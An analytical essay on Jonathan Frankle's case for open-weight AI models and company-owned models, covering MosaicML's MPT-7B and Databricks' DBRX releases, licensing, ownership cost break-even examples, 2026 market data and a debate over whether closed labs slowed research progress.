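# Jonathan Frankle's case for open-weight AI models and against concentration in a few closed labs

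## What Frankle defends, and where he speaks from

Jonathan Frankle is a computer scientist and the chief AI scientist of Databricks, a company that sells software for storing and analysing business data. Since at least 2023 he has argued that companies should be able to own and adapt the AI models they use, that researchers should share what they learn, and that a few secretive laboratories should not control the technology. He has made this case in parts, across podcasts and press interviews, rather than in one essay. Many of these conversations are mostly about something else, such as how to train a model cheaply or how a startup wins its first bank as a customer.

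Frankle worked in AI policy before he became a technologist, and policy was why he went back for a doctorate, he said in Madrona's *AI+Data in the Enterprise*, a 2025 podcast from a venture capital firm. He has taught at Georgetown Law, and The Org's *Jonathan Frankle*, a career profile, lists him as an invited expert for the AI network of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. He tends to rank his policy work on police facial recognition above everything else he has done outside research, according to UX Magazine's *Jonathan Frankle*. At MIT he became known for the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large neural network contains a much smaller one that could have learned the task about as well on its own.

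That research led to a startup, MosaicML, which sold other companies the means to train models on their own data. Naveen Rao, a technology executive who had read the work, emailed Frankle and his co-author Michael Carbin in 2020 to pitch the idea, according to MIT EECS's *Helping nonexperts build advanced generative AI models* (2024). Databricks agreed to buy MosaicML in June 2023 for roughly $1.3 billion, and Frankle joined Databricks. He still held his post there in 2026, when he described himself to the journalist Jason Hiner as the company's "risk budget" in *Why Databricks rejects AI lock-in*.

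### Three things called open

Training a language model adjusts billions of numbers, called its weights. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and change it. The developer of a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, keeps the weights private, and everyone else uses the model through a product or a paid interface (an API). The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download the weights, usually under a licence. Open-source AI in the strict sense also requires the code and enough information about the training data for an outsider to study and rebuild the model. Frankle and the press often call any model with downloadable weights "open source", so the phrase alone is little indication of whether the training data are public.

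A customer-owned model is trained or adapted for one organisation's own use, and that organisation holds the weights and need not show them to anyone. Adapting usually means fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller body of data. Training a model from scratch starts with pretraining, the largest stage, in which the model learns from an enormous body of text.

So the word "open" covers published weights, published research and a customer's ownership of a private model. Frankle defends all three, sometimes in a single answer, but a company can offer one without the others. A lab can explain its methods without releasing its weights, or release the weights and explain very little. And if a bank trains a private model on its own records, that model is more closed to outsiders than GPT-4, which people can pay to use.

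Frankle also gives different reasons for supporting published weights, open research and companies' ownership of their models. He values published weights for what other people build on them, which he told MIT EECS in 2024 is "where the magic happens". On research, he worries that laboratories will make slower progress if they stop talking to each other. On ownership, he told Madrona that everybody has a website and decides what goes on it, and that companies should likewise be able to shape AI around their own data. An argument for one of these doesn't automatically support the others. A firm that wants control of its data has no reason to publish anything, and scientific progress has little to do with whether an insurer holds its own weights.

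### Two releases, both now history

MosaicML released MPT-7B in May 2023. It was small even then, with 6.7 billion parameters, or weights, and was trained on 1 trillion tokens (word fragments). According to Databricks' *Introducing MPT-7B*, MosaicML's launch post, the training run took 9.5 days on 440 Nvidia A100 chips and cost about $200,000. That is what a customer would have paid to rent the chips, about 100,000 chip-hours at $2 each. It excludes salaries and the earlier months when runs kept failing and engineers got up at two in the morning to find out which machine had broken down. Frankle described those months in Latent Space's *MPT-7B and The Beginning of Context=Infinity*, a podcast he recorded with his colleague Abhinav Venigalla just after the release.

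In MosaicML's own tests, MPT-7B matched Meta's LLaMA-7B, with each model scoring highest on six of twelve tasks. But Meta did not allow commercial use of LLaMA, whereas MosaicML released MPT-7B under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that allows nearly anything. MosaicML (2023) did restrict the chat version to non-commercial use. The company also published its training code and the mix of ten existing text collections it had used, which brought the release close to open source in the strict sense.

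DBRX, which Databricks released in March 2024, was a much bigger undertaking. It has 132 billion parameters but uses only 36 billion at a time, because it is a mixture-of-experts model that picks four of its 16 blocks, called experts, for each input. According to Databricks' *Introducing DBRX*, the main work took three months and 3,072 Nvidia H100 chips, and the model was trained on 12 trillion tokens. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, estimated the cost at $10 million to $30 million in Interconnects' *DBRX* (2024), and thought anyone starting from scratch should at least double that.

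The same team had made a less open model, DBRX. Databricks described the training text as carefully curated but said little more about it. Lambert found the account of pretraining extremely detailed, but the account of data and fine-tuning missing. Databricks released the weights under its own licence, which required firms with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission and barred everyone from using DBRX or its outputs "to improve any other large language model". The technology writer Gareth Halfacree, in *Databricks Releases DBRX, a State-of-the-Art Generative AI LLM*, called the licence semi-open. Databricks also reserved the right to restrict, "remotely or otherwise", any use that it reasonably believed to break the terms. This fits poorly with the company's launch post, which declared that every enterprise should be able to control "its data and its destiny".

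Frankle probably didn't want all of those clauses. Lambert wrote that the people he knew at Mosaic opposed the ban on training other models, and guessed that it came from somewhere else in the chain. In May 2023, during a dispute over a fiction-writing variant called StoryWriter, Frankle had complained that using open-source licences to close things off went against their spirit. Still, Databricks released DBRX with those clauses, which shows how much a company can hold back while calling a model open.

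Neither model matters much today except as evidence about its makers. By 2025 Frankle was calling the MPT releases "quaint" and comparing them with open models of 405 billion and 680 billion parameters. At release, DBRX beat GPT-3.5 on nearly every test Databricks tried but trailed GPT-4 on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, by 73.7% to 86.4%. Databricks withdrew the thirteen-month-old model from its pay-per-token service on April 30, 2025 and pointed customers to Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, according to Microsoft's *Generative AI models maintenance policy* (Microsoft offers Databricks on its cloud). It dropped DBRX from its fine-tuning service the same day.

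The research team ended the DBRX launch post by promising "much more to come", but Frankle later talked about different work. He told Madrona in 2025 that customers no longer needed to pretrain because good open base models were available. In the 2026 interview with Hiner, he talked about custom models that his team trains for Databricks' products and about selling customers the same technology. He named no general-purpose open model to follow DBRX.

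### Who won, Linux or Windows?

Frankle does not want closed models to go away. When a host of Latent Space asked him in May 2023 what it would take for the open approach to work, he drew a comparison to operating systems. Linux is free, and anyone may copy and alter its code, while Windows belongs to Microsoft. On whether Linux or Windows had won, he said, "The answer is yes." Linux runs a huge number of servers, Microsoft remains wildly profitable, and Microsoft now builds a way to run Linux inside Windows. He would not use Linux on his own laptop, because he likes connecting to wifi and printing things, and he would not use Windows on a server.

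He expected AI to go the same way, and said that his customers were already using both OpenAI and MosaicML, for different purposes. He called GPT-4 "amazing" and said he would never promise a customer a model of that quality, but he could offer a specialised one trained on the customer's own data. A year later he made the same point about DBRX, telling MIT EECS that it would not beat GPT at everything and that nobody needs it to, because "everybody wants to solve one problem". In 2026 he told Hiner that customers should have a choice of open-source, closed-source or custom models. His employer, Databricks, takes the same approach. The Microsoft list that records DBRX's retirement also includes Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed Anthropic model that Databricks had been serving to its customers.

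Also in 2024, he said he hoped that "everybody else embraces openness the way we have". That is the furthest he has gone beyond coexistence, and he has not demanded that others do so.

Frankle's position has been steady for three years, and it is modest, so he has less to prove than someone who predicts that open models will overtake closed ones. But open models are harder to sustain than his Linux comparison suggests. Programmers improve Linux piece by piece, and each version builds on the last. An open-weight model is mostly finished when it is released, and making a much better one usually requires somebody to pay for pretraining again. Lambert raised this problem when DBRX came out. He wrote that ten million dollars for an open model is easy and a hundred million is probably doable, "but who will spend $1billion?" Databricks' history supports him to some extent, since within about a year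 the company went from offering customers its own open model to recommending Meta's. Coexistence therefore needs sponsors as well as satisfied users, and the Linux comparison gives no reason to expect that sponsors will keep paying. Frankle did not take that for granted either. In the same answer, he called the possible disappearance of the open ecosystem "the scariest thing for me".

### What he stands to gain

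Frankle has acknowledged that openness served MosaicML's commercial interests. He said on Latent Space that the company had "no incentive not to be open", because it made its money by helping customers train models and did not depend on any single secret trick. Its open models served as demonstrations that a customer who rented the same tools could also train a good model in 9.5 days. He went further and said that it would be "a disaster for our business if we didn't share", and that the founders had designed the company that way. But MosaicML kept some work for customers only, and he joked that the investors would not be happy if the company just trained models and gave them away.

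Frankle told Madrona in 2025 that MPT "led to a ton of business", and he said DBRX had been the same experience. Outsiders also saw the commercial value of releasing models. On the day MPT-7B appeared, Willison (2023) noted in *5th May 2023* that its makers were releasing the models mainly to show off their training service. Lambert called a good model the best "lead generator" a growing business can have.

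Yet in that same 2023 conversation Frankle also said, "I believe in openness fundamentally," and called himself an academic at heart. Radical Ventures' *Radical Talks, Masterclass Edition*, a later, undated write-up of a session he gave to startup founders, describes Databricks' open releases as "rarely ideological." It says the company makes them to help customers succeed, to benefit the wider field, and to prove its claims, since researchers don't believe a claim they cannot check. It would be unfair to treat "rarely ideological" as a retraction, because the wording is Radical's and it describes how a company decides what to publish, not what Frankle believes.

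The difference between them matters for predicting future releases. Someone who believes in openness on principle would want to keep releasing models after it stopped being profitable. A company that releases models as proof has less reason to continue once customers are convinced, or once Meta is giving away better ones. What happened to DBRX fits the commercial account, but we can't infer from it what Frankle believes.

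His belief seems to predate his financial interest in it. He traces it to graduate school, when his friends had the specialised chips used for AI research and he had a laptop. "Why can't we all participate?" he asked in the MIT EECS profile. He then helped found a company that would make money by letting more people participate, so it's hardly surprising that his convictions and income now align.

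By his own standard, this should make people wary. He told Madrona that people who come from a company determined to see a particular policy through are "conflicted like crazy" and "can never really be trusted". He said he does his own policy work in his spare time, not officially for Databricks, and tries to answer questions without bringing an agenda. He may well see it that way, but in 2023 he said the fear he usually raised with policymakers was that a lack of openness would slow innovation. That is a fairly definite view, and it suited his employer.

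Frankle's financial stake does not make him wrong. Companies that sell access to closed models have the opposite interest, and ignoring everyone with a stake would exclude almost everyone who has trained a large model. But his stake should affect how carefully each claim is checked. When Frankle says that companies benefit from models of their own, he is describing what he sells, so his word should count for little without outside evidence. His admission that MosaicML could not match GPT-4 is more credible because it could only lose him customers. His 2025 remark that customers can skip pretraining is also more credible, because MosaicML had set out to make pretraining affordable.

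## Why companies should be able to own their models

Frankle gave his fullest argument for ownership in June 2023, in The Cognitive Revolution podcast's episode *Your Model, Your Weights with MosaicML's Abhi Venigalla and Jonathan Frankle*. The host, Nathan Labenz, asked why a company would come to MosaicML when OpenAI also let customers adapt its models. Frankle replied that for big companies the reasons were "customization, control, and cost". A company can care about only one of these. A hospital might pay extra for control, while a startup with a popular free product might only want lower bills.

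### Customization

Some companies have far more text than they can show a model in a few examples. Frankle said customers had come to him with several hundred billion tokens, or more than a trillion. A trillion is as many as MPT-7B was trained on in total. OpenAI's customers adapted a model by supplying pairs of inputs and desired outputs, and nobody can fit a trillion tokens into such pairs. The only way Frankle saw to train a model on that much text was to do a lot more pretraining, possibly from scratch.

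Whoever pretrains a model also chooses its training data. MosaicML had "a menu" of public datasets, and a customer could ask for more code or leave out a source it disliked. Customers generally mixed public text with their own, because a model trained only on company documents would lack general knowledge. Mixing also mattered for customers who started from a finished model, because further training on narrow material can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which the model loses much of what it learned before. Frankle said there was "nothing fine" about further training on 200 billion tokens, and he hated calling it "fine-tuning".

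The argument fails if a general model can do the job when given the right documents, and Frankle's description of his customers suggests that it often can. He said most big-company work was extraction and summarisation, such as finding out what a hundred-page court ruling is about. He called these the boring, useful things that language models are best at. But a model can summarise a ruling it has just been given without having the firm's whole archive in its weights. When Labenz asked how to stop a model inventing products, Frankle's colleague Abhi Venigalla answered that listing the current products in the prompt was probably more reliable than retraining every so often.

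Frankle also said that "everybody" was training these models, because everybody has interesting data. But a company can have interesting data without needing to pretrain a model on it. His better examples are jobs that general models do badly. On the podcast he mentioned bilingual models for language pairs he would never have picked. TubeGraph, a site with machine-made video summaries, lists two more from a November 2024 podcast he recorded with the venture firm Redpoint: modelling proteins, and completing code for non-paying users, where the model has to be very fast and cheap.

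### Control

Some data cannot leave the company, either because the law forbids it or because the company won't take the risk. MosaicML could run the training inside the customer's own walled-off part of a cloud service, or on the customer's premises, so the data stayed where it was. Frankle told The Stack Overflow Podcast in 2023 that if the customer had no chips, MosaicML streamed the data through its own machines and kept none of it. He didn't want to store it "because that's risky for me".

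MosaicML's customers kept the weights of their models. Frankle contrasted this with paying for an API, where customers "can rent their own model forever" without holding it. A MosaicML customer could move the model to another host or publish it, and he said that was the customer's decision.

This matters less because a good contract can provide some of the same protection. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a September survey, counts compliance among the areas where closed models still lead. Their vendors offer security audits, terms that meet US health-privacy law and a promise not to retain data as standard. Companies that host open models may offer contractual protections too, according to *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a guide by the law firm Cooley, though the customer then has to supervise a vendor.

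A contract still leaves the data on someone else's machines, and it mostly helps after something has gone wrong. It also offers little protection when a provider retires a model. When Databricks stopped serving DBRX in 2025, a company that had downloaded the weights could keep running it, while a company that only rented it from Databricks had to move. A bank that has spent months checking one model's behaviour could justify holding a copy for that reason alone.

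### Cost, with a worked example

A language model does arithmetic with its weights for every token, so a small model is much cheaper to run than a giant one. Frankle claimed that even training a three-billion-parameter model for one field was, in many cases, cheaper than fine-tuning a model with 1.6 trillion parameters (a figure he had only heard). His claim depends on the small model being good enough and the company using it heavily.

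A company that owns its model breaks even once its savings over renting equal the fixed cost of making the model. If the model costs $200,000 to make, about what it cost to rent the chips for MPT-7B, and owning it saves $10 per million tokens, the company breaks even after 20 billion tokens, or around 40 million pages. These prices are illustrative.

The $10 saving depends on keeping the hardware busy. Suppose the rented model costs $12 per million tokens, and the company's own chips can serve the same amount for $2 when fully used. Venigalla pointed out on the Cognitive Revolution episode that the servers run around the clock whether or not requests arrive, so idle chips cost as much as busy ones. If the chips are busy for a share u of the time, the saving drops to s = 12 − 2/u. At one-sixth use the saving is zero, and owning never pays off.

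| Illustrative case | Fixed cost F | Saving s per million tokens | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips always busy | $200,000 | $10 | 20 billion tokens |
| Chips busy half the time | $200,000 | $8 | 25 billion tokens |
| Chips busy a fifth of the time | $200,000 | $2 | 100 billion tokens |
| Busy half the time, plus $100,000 for evaluation and data labelling | $300,000 | $8 | 37.5 billion tokens |
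| The same, retrained every year | $300,000 a year | $8 | 37.5 billion tokens a year |
| Always busy, but the rented price falls 80% to $2.40 | $200,000 | $0.40 | 500 billion tokens |

The $100,000 for evaluation and labelling may be too low. Frankle told Madrona in 2025 that his best guess was that Meta spent $50 million on computing for Llama 3 and $250 million on data annotation (paying people to write and label examples). A small company model probably needs much less annotation relative to computing, but at the Llama 3 ratio, F would be $1.2 million, and even the company with permanently busy chips would need 120 billion tokens.

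The price cut in the last row resembles a real one. The venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) reported in *A Change in AI Strategy* that OpenAI cut the price of Luna, one of its closed models, by more than 80% in 2026. Mozilla found that the price of the cheapest model at GPT-4's level had fallen about sixtyfold in 45 months. At that pace, the price halves every seven or eight months and falls to about a ninth of its starting level in two years. The company's own running costs may fall as well, but it has already spent F. A plan to earn back the training cost slowly therefore depends on prices falling more slowly than they have been.

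The cost argument is sound for a firm with a narrow task and enormous, steady traffic, but weak for one that asks a few thousand questions a day. I would guess most firms are closer to the second case.

### What needs public weights

Very little of this requires anyone to publish a model. MosaicML trained many models under contract for companies' internal use, and Frankle told The Stack Overflow Podcast that many of them "don't see the light of day". Those customers gained control without giving the public access to their models. A company can also move private weights to another host, as long as it holds them and its licence allows the move.

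Public weights matter most as a base to build on. They let a customer skip pretraining, which Frankle was advising by 2025. Many more companies can then own a model, but they depend on someone continuing to publish weights. Frankle doesn't seem to have worried much about this in November 2024, when, according to TubeGraph's summary, he thought that open models were "exceedingly well covered" and that Databricks should therefore work on other gaps.

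The customization argument is also weaker when a company builds on someone else's base model. Frankle complained that customers of the big APIs had no idea what was in the training data and had to hope it didn't include whatever worried them. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026, and none came with the data recipe required under the strict definition of open source. A company can test and alter these models far more freely than closed ones, but it still can't look up what they were trained on.

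The other benefit of publishing a model's weights is competition among hosts. The consultancy Forte Group argues in *Owning the Stack* that chips cost money whoever runs them, but open weights let customers choose who does. That choice helps when prices rise. In August 2026 DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that publishes its weights, raised its list price for output by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, according to Mozilla. Its customers can look for another company to run the same model, whereas customers of a closed model can only pay such an increase or switch models.

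### Do most companies need their own?

Frankle had already conceded that the best closed models were stronger overall, but in June 2023 he called the choice between GPT-4 and a company's own model "a false dichotomy". His customers used GPT-4 where it worked well and their rules allowed it, and used their own models for sensitive data or for internal processes that weren't in GPT-4's training data. In 2024 he went further and told MIT EECS that, for specific uses, DBRX was better than the closed models "with a little fine-tuning".

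That is plausible for a narrow job that stays the same, such as sorting insurance claims. It is much less convincing for an agent that must plan, write code and recover from its own mistakes over several hours, because that work depends mostly on general ability. On a test of professional knowledge work, Mozilla put Anthropic's closed Fable 5 ahead of K3, an open model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, by 92 Elo points. Elo is a rating system from chess, and a 92-point gap means winning about 63% of direct comparisons. An office might not notice the difference in a single memo but probably would over a year of memos.

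The other objection is that most companies don't need a custom model, and Frankle largely agrees. *The Mixologist Mindset*, UX Magazine's summary of a 2023 conversation, gives his rule as "If prompting works, stop." His November 2024 advice, in TubeGraph's summary, was to start by prompting an existing model to see whether AI suits the task. If it does, the company adds retrieval, which means looking up relevant documents and putting them into the prompt. Fine-tuning comes next, when it would give better quality or a smaller, cheaper model. More pretraining comes last and needs rigorous evidence that it will pay for itself.

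This is good advice, but it means the 2023 argument holds for fewer companies. In *Nuclear Fusion, No Power Lines*, an undated conversation after DeepSeek's rise, Robb Wilson asked Frankle whether long prompts had made training unnecessary. Frankle answered that some people will never need to train again, but that he still had lots of customers who were fine-tuning, and for them it was crucial.

His remarks to Madrona are harder to fit with the case for ownership. He said a customer shouldn't care whether a system relies on prompting, retrieval or fine-tuning: "You care about what it does and how much it costs." A customer who cared about nothing else would have no reason to insist on holding the weights. He was talking about technique rather than ownership, so this doesn't contradict his case. But two of the three reasons for owning a model, customization and cost, are about getting a good,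 cheap system. If a rented model provides that, control is the only reason left to own one.

### The case in 2026

By mid-2026 Frankle was talking about a different freedom, the customer's ability to leave a vendor. He told Hiner that his message to customers is "If I don't win your business every day, you can leave." He thinks a company that locks its customers in will "atrophy". He said customers can take their data with them in the open formats Delta and Iceberg, along with Unity Catalog, the open-source system that keeps track of it, but he didn't mention model weights in that answer.

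Portable data may matter more than portable weights, because a company that can swap models but can't move its records is still stuck. Yet moving the data doesn't move everything the company has built around it. *Beyond Open Weights*, a post from Splunk, another data-software vendor, calls access to weights only the beginning of control, because a company's workflows and the skills it teaches its agents can also lock it in. Even a Databricks employee, rcoluccio, wrote on the company's own blog that lock-in is a spectrum of exit costs and that open-source systems can be hard to leave. A company may be able to leave in Frankle's sense, but leaving may still be expensive.

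Customers seem to want the choice of models that Frankle favours. In November 2026 Databricks published figures from more than 10,000 organisations that use Unity Gateway, its product for sending requests to different AI models. Open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in early November, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026). Over the same period, the share of companies that had used only one provider fell from 64% to 28%.

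The two figures are decent evidence that companies want to choose among models, but almost no evidence that they want to own one. The most important limitation is that the open models counted are public ones such as GLM, DeepSeek and Llama, with no category for models that customers trained themselves. The open-weight share also covers only models that Databricks hosts, and these customers chose a product made for mixing models. The provider count includes every provider a company has used since July 20, according to Databricks' index page, so a company's total can only go up, and a single experiment in August still counts in November.

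On another gateway, Vercel's service for developers, the open-weight share depends heavily on the measure. In June 2026 open-weight models handled 29% of tokens but took under 4% of spending, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026), so their average price per token was about a tenth of the closed models' or less. Only about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers had an open model in production that month, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). By August the open share of tokens had reached 56%, Kitson (2026) reported in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*. A few heavy users with cheap, high-volume tasks could account for much of that share.

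The quality gap between open and closed models is now small enough to help Frankle's argument. Mozilla found in September that the best open model trailed the best closed one by three points on a benchmark index, at 60% of the price. It estimated the lag at about 4.4 months, close to the four months the research group Epoch AI found. Mozilla based its estimate on the length of task a model can finish, and a 4.4-month lag meant that closed models could handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. For a company with a settled task, waiting four months makes little difference. Both sides have since released stronger models, so the exact gap will have changed.

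Open models did even better on Databricks' own coding test, which is built from its engineers' work. DeepSeek V4.1 and GLM 5.3 each passed 93.1% of the tasks, Le Monde Informatique reported, while the closed models GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5 each passed 89.1%. Luna cost $0.05 per task and Opus $1.62, so a company could cut its bill by about 97% by switching from Opus to Luna, without owning a model or using an open one. In 2023 Frankle could contrast a small model that a company owned with a giant one that it rented, but closed labs now rent out cheap models too.

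Open models are still hard to get into daily use. In Mozilla's survey of developers, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both, which fits Frankle's "false dichotomy" well. But open models reached production 12 percentage points less often. Developers most often blamed the cost of infrastructure (27%) and concerns about security, privacy or compliance (26%), while only 17% said the models weren't good enough. The security and privacy concerns are a problem for Frankle's argument, since those are two of the main things control is supposed to improve. Holding the weights lets a company build a secure system, but someone still has to do that work, and Databricks sells help with it.

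Companies may benefit from open models even if they never use one. The analyst Nick Patience argues in *Patience on AI* (2026) that open weights limit what closed labs can charge, even if open models don't gain market share. The evidence is suggestive at best. Open models' share on Databricks' gateway peaked at about 33% in September and settled near 31% as OpenAI cut its prices, but Le Monde Informatique warned against inferring cause and effect from the timing. If Patience is right, this benefit comes from the publication of open models rather than from ownership, and it weakens the cost argument for ownership. Each price cut that open models force on the closed labs reduces what a company would save by owning a model, and so leaves fewer companies with a financial reason to train one.

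## Why he fears a few closed labs

Frankle fears a few closed labs mostly because of their effect on research. On the Latent Space podcast in May 2023, he said labs had made progress by exchanging ideas, because each one alone has "a bit of a monoculture". Now the big labs had stopped sharing, he said. He expected progress to slow and feared that research outside those labs would wither. He said he had been warning policymakers about this for years, "and it's finally happened."

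### Shared papers and monocultures

There is good evidence that sharing helped. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind almost every language model since, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. MosaicML also borrowed heavily. Its MPT-7B used a Stanford group's fast way of computing attention (the step in which a transformer relates words to one another), and some of its training text came from a collection Google had assembled for an earlier model. The company's first success came from combining known techniques. Its founders read up on ways to speed up training and combined several until an image classifier trained four times as fast, according to MIT EECS. The speedup took 17 separate changes.

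Sharing also saves money. Frankle's colleague Abhinav Venigalla recalled a Google paper on one narrow training question whose experiments must have cost a few million dollars. Because Google published it, nobody else needed to pay for the same experiments.

A story Frankle told later in the interview comes close to an example of a lab's monoculture, which he didn't describe directly. He had been unimpressed by GPT-2 and then GPT-3 because he doubted that making a text predictor bigger would make it useful. He said nearly everybody was wrong about this, because otherwise Google, Facebook and Microsoft would have had great language models long before OpenAI, which "made a very strange bet" and won. If only a few places can make such bets, the field will probably miss some good ones.

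But the same story also counts against his argument, because OpenAI won by ignoring what most researchers believed, and a lab that reads everyone's papers may end up sharing their beliefs. Google published the transformer, and six years later the whole field was still using it with few changes. Frankle had a wager with another researcher that it would last. His argument is therefore stronger on wasted effort than on variety, since sharing everything saves labs work but may also make them more alike.

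He also exaggerated how closed the labs had become. He called MosaicML, which had about 15 researchers, "one of the biggest open research labs left in industry". Meta had published LLaMA and a paper describing it only three months earlier. In January 2025 DeepSeek published how it trained a reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering), four months after OpenAI unveiled one and gave few details. Still, he was right about the largest American labs. Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that labs "rarely share" the data they collect on their own pretraining.

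Frankle called the possible end of the open-source ecosystem "the scariest thing for me", and compared it to the fate of information retrieval, the academic study of how to search large collections of documents. He said he often heard academics ask what had happened to that field, and his answer was that it disappeared in 1999 because Google came along and nobody cared about such research once a company had a database the size of the web.

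The field still exists. Its main conference meets every year, and the retrieval step that companies now add to their prompts grew out of its work. But universities lost the chance to study search as most people used it, because Google had the index of the web and the records of what users clicked. Secrecy wasn't the main cause. Google's founders had described their ranking method in 1998, while they were still at Stanford, and more papers would not have given a university its own index. The example is better evidence that scale excludes people than that closed research does.

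### A million saved models

Frankle also wanted many people to be able to run experiments. He said researchers can't learn what makes models work, or what makes them safe and reliable, from one or two expensive training runs. They need dozens, so each has to be cheap. He compared the need for many runs to biology, where nobody tries a drug on one cell and declares that it works. His own lottery ticket experiments began on a laptop, and he had to beg for a single K80, an Nvidia chip, to go further. When he cleared out his storage after his doctorate, he deleted more than a million checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training.

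His team's trouble with training data shows how much was still unknown. One of the best text collections they tested was C4, a 2019 scrape of the web that Google had cleaned with crude rules. Google removed anything containing the word "JavaScript", a curly brace or a term from a list of bad words that included "gay". Another collection, supposedly cleaned the same way but drawn from more scrapes, did much worse in English, and Frankle had no idea why. He also didn't know whether it was better to train a hundred times on ten billion excellent tokens or once on a trillion mediocre ones.

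That last question now has a partial answer, at least for large models. In *pretraining progress is mostly data*, the podcaster Dwarkesh argues that filtering text very strictly forces a developer to repeat what remains dozens of times, which gives worse results than using a bigger collection of lower average quality. If his title is right, an outsider who gets only the weights lacks the data, which matters most for building the next model.

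Published weights let outsiders study what a finished model does, but they usually need more to study how it came to do it. For example, Databricks released the finished DBRX base model and a version tuned to follow instructions, but not the training text or copies of the model saved partway through training.

| What an outsider might want to do | What it takes | Possible with DBRX? |
|---|---|---|
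| See which of the model's 16 experts handle a prompt | Weights | Yes |
| Fine-tune the model and measure what changes | Weights | Yes, within the licence |
| Check whether test questions were in the training text | Training data | No |
| Watch a skill appear during training | Intermediate checkpoints | No |
| Retrain without one source and compare | Data, code and a lot of chips | No |

MosaicML had disclosed enough about MPT-7B for a well-funded sceptic to try to repeat the run. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, went further in 2023, releasing its small Pythia models with their training text and 154 checkpoints per model. By contrast, nobody outside Databricks can reimplement DBRX, which matters a great deal by Frankle's own standard. He said he had learned to "believe nothing until I've implemented it myself", because MosaicML had many times found that a paper left out some important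 caveat.

Weights alone can still support useful science. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that labs use perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, to help set the pace of AI development. One obvious doubt was whether models would keep improving through later training even if their perplexity stayed the same. Eight days later, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated this improvement using open-weight reasoning models. At a fixed perplexity, their scores on a broad capability index rose about 52% as fast as those of the best open models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov was not sure that the result holds for closed models, and outsiders, who lack access to the base versions, can't repeat the test on them.

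### Did progress slow?

It didn't. Along with his proposal, Pachocki published the log-perplexity of 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5. For a text of N tokens, log-perplexity is

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | the tokens before it)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A perfect predictor would score 0. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the scores for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. OpenAI had measured them on code of its own that it kept out of training. The scores fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Since perplexity is e to the power L, those rates mean that perplexity first fell by about 2% a year and then by about 14%. At those rates, L fell further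 in the nine months to November 2026 than in the three years before.

AI progress did not slow down in the years when pretraining improved slowly. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, and that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, respectively. Epoch AI's April report, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

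The factor of seven is less certain than the lack of a slowdown. OpenAI admits that it tested on a small amount of text. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the graph's shape is a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Two broader capability indices show no matching break in trend. The Swedish site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that METR's researchers have suggested this mismatch might arise because models differ in how well they use several output tokens.

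gw (2026) offers a simpler explanation in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and then the benefits of two years of research arrived at once. That would make the jump less impressive, but it would also make it a little harder to argue that Frankle was simply wrong. He would expect a monoculture to leave one lab stuck for two years while its competitors may have known the way out. Whether any competitor did know is not public.

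The evidence refutes an overall slowdown, so Frankle's prediction was wrong in that form. AI might still have advanced even faster if the labs had kept sharing, but nobody can test that from OpenAI's curve, because there is no curve from a world in which the labs stayed open to compare it with. This claim is weaker than the one Frankle took to policymakers, and much harder to check.

Fast progress also leaves open who gets to take part, and Frankle's fears about that look better founded than they did in 2023. Mills (2026) reported in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies hold models far more powerful than any they have released. More than two dozen sources described the internal debates, including one over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. An Anthropic mathematician had already used an unreleased version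 of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had stood for more than 150 years. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that it had no current plans to release a model it called Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Its staff were using that model heavily for coding and generating data.

In 2023, outsiders couldn't see inside GPT-4 but could pay to use it. Frankle assumed this kind of access when he described how open and closed models could coexist. If companies keep their best models internal, outsiders can't use them at all. Employees who want this cite safety, but the companies haven't decided to do it. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, while Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

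Labs have resumed some sharing. Pachocki wrote that publishing OpenAI's scores gave competitors a clearer picture of where it stood, but that shared safety measures were urgent enough to outweigh this. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, called the publication "great and rare transparency". Less than two weeks later, Kaplan published Anthropic's curve in return. This is only a small version of the exchange that Frankle missed, because he wanted labs to share ideas, and rivals can learn from such a curve how good a lab's models are but not how to build one.

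### Knowledge or power?

Frankle has said much less about political power than about lost knowledge, who can take part in research, and competition between suppliers. In the same 2023 interview, he said that nobody had built artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as broadly capable as a person, and that he didn't think anyone was close. That may be why he didn't dwell on who would govern it.

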